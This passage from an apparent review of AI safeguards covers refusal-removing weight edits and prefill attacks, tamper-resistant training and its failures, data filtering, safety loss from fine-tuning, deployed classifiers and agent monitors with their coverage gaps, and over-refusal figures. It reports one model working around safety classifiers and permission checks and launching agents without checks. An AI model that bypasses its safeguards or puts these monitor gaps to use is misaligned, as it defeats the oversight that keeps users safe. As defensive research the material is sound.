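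Text models provide more direct evidence. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found the direction that separates a model's states on harmful requests from its states on harmless ones, and edited the weights to remove it. D'Incà and colleagues had used a direction of this kind to strengthen refusals. After the edits, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 85–97% of the requests in three tests, up from 5–13%. Its score on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 68% to 67% after one such edit. The success rates somewhat overstate what a single edit achieves, because a request counted as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked.

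*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuning suppressed refusals in models that take sound as input, although the models could still detect harm internally. Recognising a harmful request and refusing it seem to be partly separate in these models, so an attacker has to disable only the refusal.

### Training against simulated tampering

Tamper-resistant training tries to make refusals survive changes to the weights. The best-known method, TAR, works much like adversarial training, but the simulated attacker changes the weights instead of the input. At each step, the algorithm takes the current model, runs a short harmful fine-tuning attack on it and measures how willingly the damaged version complies. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next damaged version will refuse more. In simplified notation, TAR minimises:

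E over attacks a of [ L_refuse( a(θ) ) ] + λ L_keep(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and a(θ) for the weights after attack a. L_refuse is high when the attacked model is more likely to give a harmful answer than to refuse. L_keep is high when the model does badly on ordinary requests before the attack, and λ sets how much L_keep counts.

A method called SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. A gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would raise a model's error most. SEAM compares the gradient for harmful answers with the gradient for ordinary ones:

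L_backfire = cos( g_harmful, g_ordinary )

Minimising this pushes the two gradients in opposite directions. An attacker who makes the model better at harmful answers should then make it worse at everything else, leaving it of little use. SEAM also adds terms that discourage harmful answers and preserve polite refusals.

Like adversarial training, both methods prepare the model only for attacks similar to the simulated ones. Kuo and colleagues' version of TAR simulated between 4 and 16 steps of harmful fine-tuning at a time. An attacker with a copy of the model can run thousands of steps, or use an attack other than fine-tuning.

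### TamperBench

Developers of these defences have tested them in very different ways. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers often claim their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers usually break them within several hundred. TamperBench tests the defences against the same set of attacks.

The main experiment covered 21 text-only models with up to 8 billion parameters and nine kinds of tampering. Six kinds fine-tune the model on harmful data in some form, two fine-tune it on harmless data, and one alters its internal states while it runs. For each model and attack, an automated search tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%.

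That limit excludes models that comply with everything but are too damaged to be useful. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3 8B answered 18% of the exam questions correctly, down from 59%.

The researchers measured harm with StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when an answer complies and is specific and convincing. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after the attack that worked best on each. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models did no better in a smaller experiment, where Qwen3 32B scored 0.86 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples.

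Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had already hardened. Only the TAR version did noticeably better than the undefended model under deliberate tampering, with a worst-case score of 0.76 instead of 0.88 (lower is better). But before any attack, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of that gap came from answers that didn't follow the required format, but TAR still scored only 24% when a more lenient grader accepted any format.

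Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves, including new versions of TAR and of CRL (another of the hardened models), to three 8-billion-parameter models. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD changed the average harm score after deliberate tampering by no more than 0.04 on the two models with full post-training. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' exam scores from around 40% to under 10%, and the models still became harmful when attacked. CTRL's method may not have caused its loss of ability, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same mix of data led to a similar loss.

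None of the ten defences tested across both experiments held against the full set of attacks. TAR did make some attacks less effective. After harmful tampering, the model defended with TAR still refused 38% of requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. Its average harm score, measured by a second method, was 0.41, against 0.76 without the defence. However, an attacker with the weights can keep trying attacks until one works.

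### Attacks without retraining

Kuo and colleagues asked whether someone even needs to retrain a defended model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with SEAM and TAR and tried two simple attacks. One was the weight edit that removes the direction linked to refusal. The other supplies the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers:

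| Test | Defence | No attack | Opening words supplied | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | none | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | none | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
| HarmBench | none | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
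| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

SEAM lowered the success rate before any attack but did almost nothing to stop the weight edit. It guards against fine-tuning, which the edit doesn't use. Kuo and colleagues argue that these models already have a great deal of harmful knowledge from pretraining, so an attacker usually only has to remove the refusals.

TAR looks considerably better, but its results are inconsistent. The main results give a success rate of 33% on HarmBench, while a breakdown by number of tries gives 77% for what appears to be the same search. On BeaverTails, the edit succeeded against TAR 83% of the time in a later experiment, compared with 26% earlier. The training settings may have differed, but the low figures in the table are still weak grounds for trusting TAR.

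The defences also made the model less capable. MMLU scores were 68% for the undefended model, 63% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.1% to about 2.5% with either defence. Hossain and colleagues also found a large loss of capability with TAR, using weights released by its developers, so a single bad training run is unlikely to be the cause.

The later experiment added three more defences (RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster). Harmful fine-tuning succeeded 76.6% of the time on the undefended model. On the five defended models, the success rate ranged from 50.4% with TAR to 75.8%.

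Kuo and colleagues propose adding the weight edit to the attacks simulated during training. This extra training alone lowered the edit's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 99% to 65% but did nothing against harmful fine-tuning. Combined with TAR, it brought the rates to 67% for the edit and 43% for fine-tuning. On Gemma 3 1B, the extra training alone made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. The combination improves on TAR alone, but an attacker who can choose between the two methods would still succeed about two thirds of the time.

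### Filtering the pretraining data

Every defence so far tries to stop a model from using knowledge it already has. A developer could instead keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this by filtering the data before pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. They removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

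Their filter works in two stages. First, a program passes any document that contains fewer than two terms from a list of technical words, which clears more than 90% of documents with almost no computing. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then checks the rest and rejects those it rates as dangerous. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing that training took. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list caught, about 8% of the collection.

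O'Brien and colleagues trained several text-only models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full training data and some on versions filtered to remove dangerous topics. The filtered models had much less knowledge of those topics and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about the removed topics, over 10,000 steps. The models substantially resisted this, more than ten times as much as models given the best defences after training.

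Filtered models could still use the missing facts when the researchers put them in the prompt, as a search tool might. Adding Circuit Breakers, one of the trained defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke, helped against this. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the facts. With a VLM, someone could presumably supply them as a photograph of a textbook page.

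Filtering also helps only with harms that depend on rare knowledge. A biology filter would not have stopped Gemma from learning racist answers about faces, because stereotypes require no expertise. Developers can't use filtering on a model that has already been trained, and for a VLM the filter would have to cover pictures and captions too. O'Brien and colleagues did not test images or a model trained to chat.

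*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that slow recovery of dangerous knowledge during fine-tuning doesn't prove that the knowledge was missing. Different sets of weights can give identical outputs but respond differently to fine-tuning. Rewriting some of the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model's weights without changing its answers made it recover the knowledge more slowly than the strictly filtered model. The attack lasted only 293 steps, so this result concerns early recovery more than the full 10,000 steps.

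Research on better data filters has used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that models can learn from short passages inside otherwise harmless documents, and that deleting whole documents to remove those passages also discards a lot of useful text. Its filter removes individual tokens instead.

*DETER* (2026) goes further and uses some of the removed text to train the model against learning the topic. In its largest model, with about a billion parameters, relearning then took roughly 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. But that was still only about 2 million tokens (0.01% of the pretraining data), which a determined user could easily collect. The models are small, and "relearning" here means matching an unfiltered model's predictions of medical text, so the figure isn't directly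 comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*.

### Losing safety by accident

Most people fine-tune a model for ordinary tasks, such as reading invoices or answering questions about their products, but even this can weaken its refusals. Visual training can have the same effect on a language model. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds that the loss tends to be greater when fine-tuning changes more of the parameters. In the clearest measurement on a VLM, *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) reports that Qwen2-VL 7B failed to refuse 0.38% of harmful queries before general-purpose fine-tuning and 45.38% after it.

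Harmless fine-tuning doesn't always do this. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, fine-tuned three text-only models on 1,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers and found their safety almost intact. They got a very different result from harmless requests that they had reworded so that the original model tended to refuse them, each paired with the same helpful answer as before. An AI judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help):

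| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless examples | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Harmless examples the model tended to refuse | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| Harmful examples | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

Wang and colleagues attribute this to training that teaches a model to answer requests it used to refuse. Harmful examples have this effect, and so do harmless examples that the model used to refuse. What the model learns from harmless requests can carry over to harmful ones.

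The loss of refusals from fine-tuning carries over to other requests only if the model can't find a narrower rule. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used two datasets, and the original model refused more than 90% of the training requests in each. The attack success rate after fine-tuning was 5% for the dataset with an obvious pattern that the model could learn to ignore, and 69% for the one without. They ran each condition only once, but the difference is large.

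To reduce over-refusal, a hospital might collect harmless questions about drug doses that a model wrongly refuses and fine-tune the model to answer them. Those examples share the property that weakened safety in this study. The hospital's data would probably do less damage, because Wang and colleagues searched for wording that provoked refusals, and most of the harm appeared only when such examples made up more than 70% of the data. Checking the data for harmful content wouldn't reveal the problem, because Llama Guard flagged none of the reworded examples. Testing the model on ordinary requests wouldn't reveal it either, because one of the weakened models refused 3.5% of those, compared with 3.0% before fine-tuning.

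The audio study also found that the choice of harmless data matters. Harmless recordings selected for closeness to harmful ones raised jailbreak success from single digits to as much as 87.12%. In TamperBench, both kinds of harmless fine-tuning made models more harmful, though the search looked for the worst of 40 settings, whereas a typical company would use one. None of these results explains why Qwen2-VL lost so many refusals. Its training data may have contained many examples the model would once have refused, or refusals on images may be easier to lose.

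A company that fine-tunes a model can use defences that nobody can force an attacker to use. One is SaLoRA, a form of LoRA that keeps its changes away from the parts of a model that matter most for refusals. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model refused 82% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 95% after ordinary LoRA on harmless data, and 99% after SaLoRA on harmless data. But when 5% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, attacks succeeded 84% of the time with SaLoRA and at least 94% of the time with ordinary LoRA. A company that uses SaLoRA on scraped or customer-written data therefore also has to clean that data.

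Some tamper-resistant methods may be more useful against accidental loss of safety than against deliberate attackers. Hossain and colleagues ran a weaker attack of at most 64 steps, with 2% harmful data, which may be closer to an accident. A tuned version of Booster lowered the harm score on Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but the score on the base version of Llama 3 8B was still 0.41. CRL also lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning, from 0.35 to 0.26.

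### Which users each defence protects

| Defence | User who wants harm | User who fine-tunes for ordinary work | User who changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | can remove them | may lose some, depending on the data | protected as in laboratory tests |
| Tamper-resistant training | needs more effort at most | may lose fewer refusals | gains nothing and may get a less able model |
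| Filtered pretraining data | has to supply the missing knowledge | probably keeps the protection | has a model without that knowledge |
| Separate guard | leaves it out | keeps its full accuracy, if they run it | gets added protection, if they run it |

The guard is the easiest part for an attacker to remove, but the trained refusals are not much harder. People share edited models, so one skilled person can spare many others the work. Filtering is the only defence here that still has some effect once the refusals are gone, and it covers only certain kinds of harm.

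Users who don't modify the model benefit most from ordinary safety training. They get it by default, along with any over-refusal, and fine-tuning attacks don't concern them. But if they build a public service on the model, customers may attack it with images optimised on the same weights. Adversarial training helps against this, and so does a guard whose identity and settings the service keeps private.

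A separate guard is most valuable to a company that fine-tunes a model for ordinary work. The guard has its own weights, so fine-tuning the main model can't weaken it. Suppose fine-tuning raises the share of harmful requests the model complies with from 1% to 40%, and the guard misses 10% of harmful answers. Of 1,000 harmful requests, 400 would get a harmful answer without the guard and 40 with it. Before fine-tuning, only one would have got a harmful answer with the guard in place, so the company should still retest the model's refusals, with images as well as text.

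Other external safeguards lack this advantage because they depend on the main model. AdaShield's safety prompt stays the same after fine-tuning, but the model may no longer follow it. ECSO asks the model to judge its own answers, which a damaged model may do badly. Fine-tuning tends to suppress the signs of refusal that HiddenDetect relies on. A probe trained to recognise harm rather than refusal might keep working longer if VLMs, like the audio models, can still detect harm after fine-tuning.

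## What developers deploy in practice

OpenAI and Anthropic protect their most capable hosted models with trained refusals, classifiers and restrictions on particular users. Their documents are good evidence of what they deployed, but rarely of how much protection each layer adds. Most of the figures come from text requests about biology or cybersecurity, so they are weak evidence of how well the safeguards work on images.

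### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic offers one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, but only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with them, the two have identical weights. Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that block risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic relaxes some of these for Mythos 5.1. Because these safeguards are external, Anthropic doesn't have to train a second model for vetted users.

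Developers can pass a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. With the earlier Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 took over many biology questions in this way. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected questions sometimes comically broad. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the model scored about as well as the less restricted Mythos 5 where its classifiers did not trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they did. When the classifiers flagged a harmless question, the user could therefore still get an answer, though a somewhat worse one.

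Anthropic set a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers because the model is better at cyberattacks, and it expects and accepts that they will block some harmless requests. They produce fewer of these false alarms than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. These comparisons alone don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter a false alarm.

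Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having more permissive ones. Safeguards may therefore have slightly affected some of its results, so it may not be a clean test of what training achieves without classifiers.

Those results were mixed. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, a standing prompt with safety instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests in both single exchanges and longer conversations. So even a leading developer uses a safety prompt to make up for some of what training missed. A company that builds its own product on the model would presumably need its own prompt to get the same benefit.

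### Refusal training in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI uses adversarial training on its largest models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an automated attacker whose attempts help train Astra to resist jailbreaks and prompt injection. The VLMs in laboratory tests of adversarial training had at most 13 billion parameters, so Astra is evidence that a developer can use a related method on a frontier model. However, GPT-Red attacks by writing prompts, whereas SafeMLLM and ProEAT optimise embeddings or pixels.

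OpenAI tested the trained refusals with the production classifiers switched off. Attacker models wrote a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and the table shows how often each tested model refused to give unsafe help. GPT-5.6 Sol is from the previous generation. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models in the same family as Astra.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
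|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The improvement looks larger than it would on ordinary jailbreaks, because the attacker models were instructed to write prompts that beat earlier GPT models. Astra's own scores are more convincing because half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra had to resist some attacks unlike those it had trained on.

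GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available even though prompts of this kind got past its high-risk biology refusals 94% of the time. Its protection against such attacks must have depended heavily on the classifiers around it.

Astra's training also made it refuse more harmless biology requests. On OpenAI's own tests, Astra handled 99.8% of severe requests safely, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless ones, up from 1.1%. GPT-6 Sol refused 3.6% of harmless requests and GPT-6 Luna 4.2%. OpenAI says in its summary that Astra improves on both safety and needless refusals, but it bases that claim on a different, broader set of requests. A biologist would probably notice the increase in refusals.

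SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that studies biological risks, found a similar pattern when it tested Astra with safeguards on. Counting evasive answers as refusals, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Wrongful refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. Because SecureBio tested the model and its safeguards together, neither change can be attributed to the training or the classifiers alone.

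Trained refusals normally have no threshold that developers can adjust after release. OpenAI partly overcame this limit by training Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it can apply to users it has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Under the stricter boundary, Astra refuses most cybersecurity requests that could serve either attack or defence. Both sets of refusals are in the weights, but a decision made outside the model determines which one applies. OpenAI would presumably have to retrain the model to put the boundary anywhere else.

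### The classifiers around the model

OpenAI's classifiers work in two tiers. A fast classifier first checks whether a message concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model reasons about the response, assigns it to a category of harm and blocks it if the risk is high. Some of the fast classifiers read Astra's internal states, as PGuard does. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI introduced these with GPT-5.6. The company trains and tunes them separately for each model.

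For some higher-risk uses, these activation probes also monitor the answer as Astra generates it. If a probe detects signs that harmful content is coming, the system stops showing new text to the user while a second check reviews the content. The system then blocks the answer or lets it continue, so only users whose answers are flagged have to wait.

Anthropic seems to use much the same design. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, reports that a probe in Claude Opus 5 screens all traffic for cyber misuse and passes flagged conversations to a trained language-model classifier. NeuralTrust compares this design with its own kind of product and has a commercial interest in the result, but the design makes sense because the classifier, which takes more compute, runs only on what the probe flags.

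Classifiers cover a narrower range of topics than refusal training does. OpenAI describes its two-tier monitor only for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Fable 5's classifiers also covered these fields, and *Behold Mythos!*, an article about the launch, adds distillation (training another model on the original model's answers) and work on building advanced AI. A request for help with fraud made through an image would fall outside these categories, so the provider would probably rely more on the model's own refusals.

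OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them, so that they fail on different attacks. This is a sensible precaution, but it is harder to tell whether it worked. Astra's refusals failed on 8.5% of the cybersecurity prompts. With a hypothetical classifier miss rate of 10% across all those prompts, 0.85% would get past both layers if the failures were independent, and 8.5% would if the classifiers missed every prompt the model failed to refuse. To find the real figure, OpenAI would have to run the same prompts with the classifiers on and publish the result alongside the 8.5%.

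OpenAI did test the layers together, but with different attacks and a different definition of success. Four private organisations tried to jailbreak the system and could see which stage had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which covered how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocked and how well the model still worked afterwards, so a single harmful answer might not have counted. OpenAI's own testers, who could read Astra's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits. The company added countermeasures and is still testing them.

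Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which does not rule out less serious ones. OpenAI withholds some details of its safeguards because they could help attackers. This is reasonable, but it means outsiders must take much of the assessment on trust.

While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. These cases, along with a few in which the model launched other agents without permission checks, made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions.

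### Gaps between interfaces

A provider has to connect an external safeguard to every route into the model. OpenAI also runs a separate monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions when Astra works as an agent. The monitor looks for unauthorised actions, such as deleting files or sending out private data, and can pause the conversation.

The monitor doesn't cover Astra in the Chat Completions API, a developer interface in which the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. On another interface, some requests arrive without a lasting conversation identifier. The monitor can still send alerts about these requests, but it can't link them or pause the work automatically. It also runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step, so a harmful action can finish before the monitor reacts.

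These gaps concern an agent's mistakes more than harmful requests from users, but they still show a practical advantage of trained behaviour, which comes with the model no matter which interface a customer chooses.

### Measures against accounts

Hosted providers can also apply safeguards to individual accounts. When an account reaches OpenAI's risk thresholds for biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, OpenAI reviews it more closely with software and sometimes with a human reviewer. It can then monitor the account more, apply stricter blocking, limit its access or close it, so a heavy user need not lose the account over a few false alarms.

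Many people reach the model through another company's app, and OpenAI sees only that company's account. That company can attach a safety identifier for each of its users, which lets OpenAI restrict one person without cutting off the whole app. OpenAI describes the identifier as optional, so its benefit depends on how many companies use it.

Someone can also split a harmful task into steps that each look harmless and spread them over several conversations or accounts. OpenAI includes this in the threats it plans for, and no check on a single request could reliably catch it. Stored conversations could help developers find these attempts. thezvi notes that Fable 5 users had to accept 30 days of data retention, which some businesses with confidential images may be unwilling to accept.

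Vetted access works in the other direction by loosening restrictions for people with a good reason. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme does this for cybersecurity. The table shows the share of tasks that users could complete with Astra:

| Cybersecurity task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a proof-of-concept exploit | 2.4% | 92% |
| Testing a system by attacking it | 7.4% | 76.9% |

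Finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities reached 100% with Daybreak Blue. On another test, of arbitrary advanced cyber requests, Astra still fully completed only 3.5%.

These differences are very large for a single model, and they show how much the standard safeguards limit legitimate work. A defender who needs an exploit to prove that a flaw is real gets almost no help without special access. It is unclear from the figures whether the classifiers or the trained refusals were responsible, because users in the programme get both fewer refusals and different safeguards. The figures also cover cybersecurity work, not images.

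### A prompt tested with and without

One OpenAI experiment does isolate an external safeguard. The company gave its models tasks in realistic workplace software, including email, browsers and sales tools. Ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made it easy to do damage, although every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the agent when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. The table shows how often something went wrong:

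| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The instructions cut the older models' failure rates by more than half but hardly changed Astra's. Even without them, Astra failed less often than any older model did with them. This suggests that an added prompt helps most when the model's own training is weak, and can add little when that training is good.

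Astra is also more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so safety training may explain only part of the difference. With the policy, Astra's unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its leaks of private data stayed at about 4.5%. The experiment measured careless actions, so a prompt might work better or worse against someone trying to get harmful help.

Training is harder to test this way because the developer needs a version of the model without it. Anthropic has such versions and lets outside evaluators test the model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. It does this under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which documents how it assesses and reduces serious risks. It uses the framework to comply with California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Publishing results from both versions on the same harmful requests with images would help settle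 how much protection the training provides.

### What the developers test with images

Image input is now common in these products. Anthropic, for example, lists text and images as inputs for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model released in September 2026. Safety results for images are much less detailed than those for text.

OpenAI gave Astra disallowed requests that combined text and images and measured how often the response was safe. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, except for a slight drop on hateful content that was not statistically significant. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna performed about as well as the models they replaced and improved significantly on erotic content.

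This test covers harmful requests with pictures in general, not attacks that put the request into the picture as text or optimise the pixels. The jailbreak tests do involve a determined attacker, but they have categories for biology, violence and cybersecurity and no separate score for images. Astra's 97.3% on high-risk biology prompts is therefore not a measure of its resistance to FigStep. An attacker who optimises pixels would at least have to do so on some other model first, and in Weng and colleagues' tests such images lost most of their effect when transferred.

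The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a similar emphasis. Its contents page lists tests of how well the model reads charts and documents and uses a computer, but has no separate heading for harmful requests with images. Anthropic may include images in its broader safety tests, but a weakness specific to images could go unnoticed in a combined score.

The best outside evidence on models that operate software from a screen comes from prompt injection tests by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. It used 1,810 attacks on coding, tool use and computer use, and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of individual attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding in 15 tries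 at that rate. The results probably differ because Gray Swan's attacks were harder or because Astra's resistance was much weaker than average in a few scenarios.

### Guards for open-weight models

With an open-weight model, the developer can supply a guard, but the deployer decides whether to run it. Meta's Llama Guard 4 checks text and images together. Google's ShieldGemma 2 checks only images, so a deployer who also wants to check the typed request needs a second guard. Even then, the two guards can miss harm that arises only from the combination of text and image.

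Alibaba's Qwen3-VL accepts images, but its Qwen3Guard checks only text. Developers who deploy Qwen3-VL therefore have to find a guard that checks images elsewhere or rely on the model's trained refusals.

The averages that Zhu and colleagues measured show why a deployer could easily choose the wrong guard. The table gives F1 scores, with a dash where a guard has no image result. It includes GuardReasoner-VL, which comes from university researchers, for comparison.

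| Guard | Requests, text | Requests, images | Answers, text | Answers, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 62.8% | 38.8% | 60.0% | 42.7% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 71.4% | – | 60.3% | – |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 79.5% | – | 72.9% | – |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 80.0% | – | 71.1% | – |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose setting | 84.2% | – | 76.3% | – |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 80.0% | 76.1% | 75.8% | 63.4% |

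NVIDIA makes the two Nemotron guards. All four text-only guards score higher than Llama Guard 4 on text requests, so someone who chose a guard by its text score could end up with one that can't process images. Llama Guard 4 can process them, but it scores low on images in these tests, which don't follow Meta's policy.

Newer guards have begun to close this gap. In *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested three that accept images with text: Nemotron-Guard-3.5, SingGuard-4B and Shieldstral-1.0-3B, which is apparently from Mistral. These and three other guards that read only some types of input caught between 9.7% and 59.6% of 11,024 harmful requests. But the requests were for video generators, and many had harmful content hidden in sound or video that the guards could not receive. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about how well the image-and-text guards would protect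 a VLM.

The same benchmark's result for GuardReasoner-Omni, which received every type of input, is more relevant. The 3-billion-parameter version caught 71% of the harmful requests that combined text with an image. In its developers' own tests, it averaged an F1 of 91.9% on image requests. Recall and F1 measure different things, but a gap this large is a good reason for deployers to test a guard on their own images before relying on it. Across all types of input, the guard caught 86% of direct requests but only 51% of jailbreaks.

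The benchmark also included Seedance 2.0, a hosted video service with commercial safeguards. Attacks succeeded 34% of the time against it and between 73% and 92% of the time against three open models. This gap resembles the one Jia and colleagues found between hosted and open-weight VLMs, and the evidence has the same weakness. Outsiders cannot switch off Seedance's safeguards, so its filters, its training or its ability to produce the requested scene could all explain the lower rate. Attacks that combined text, sound and video still succeeded against Seedance 66% of the time.
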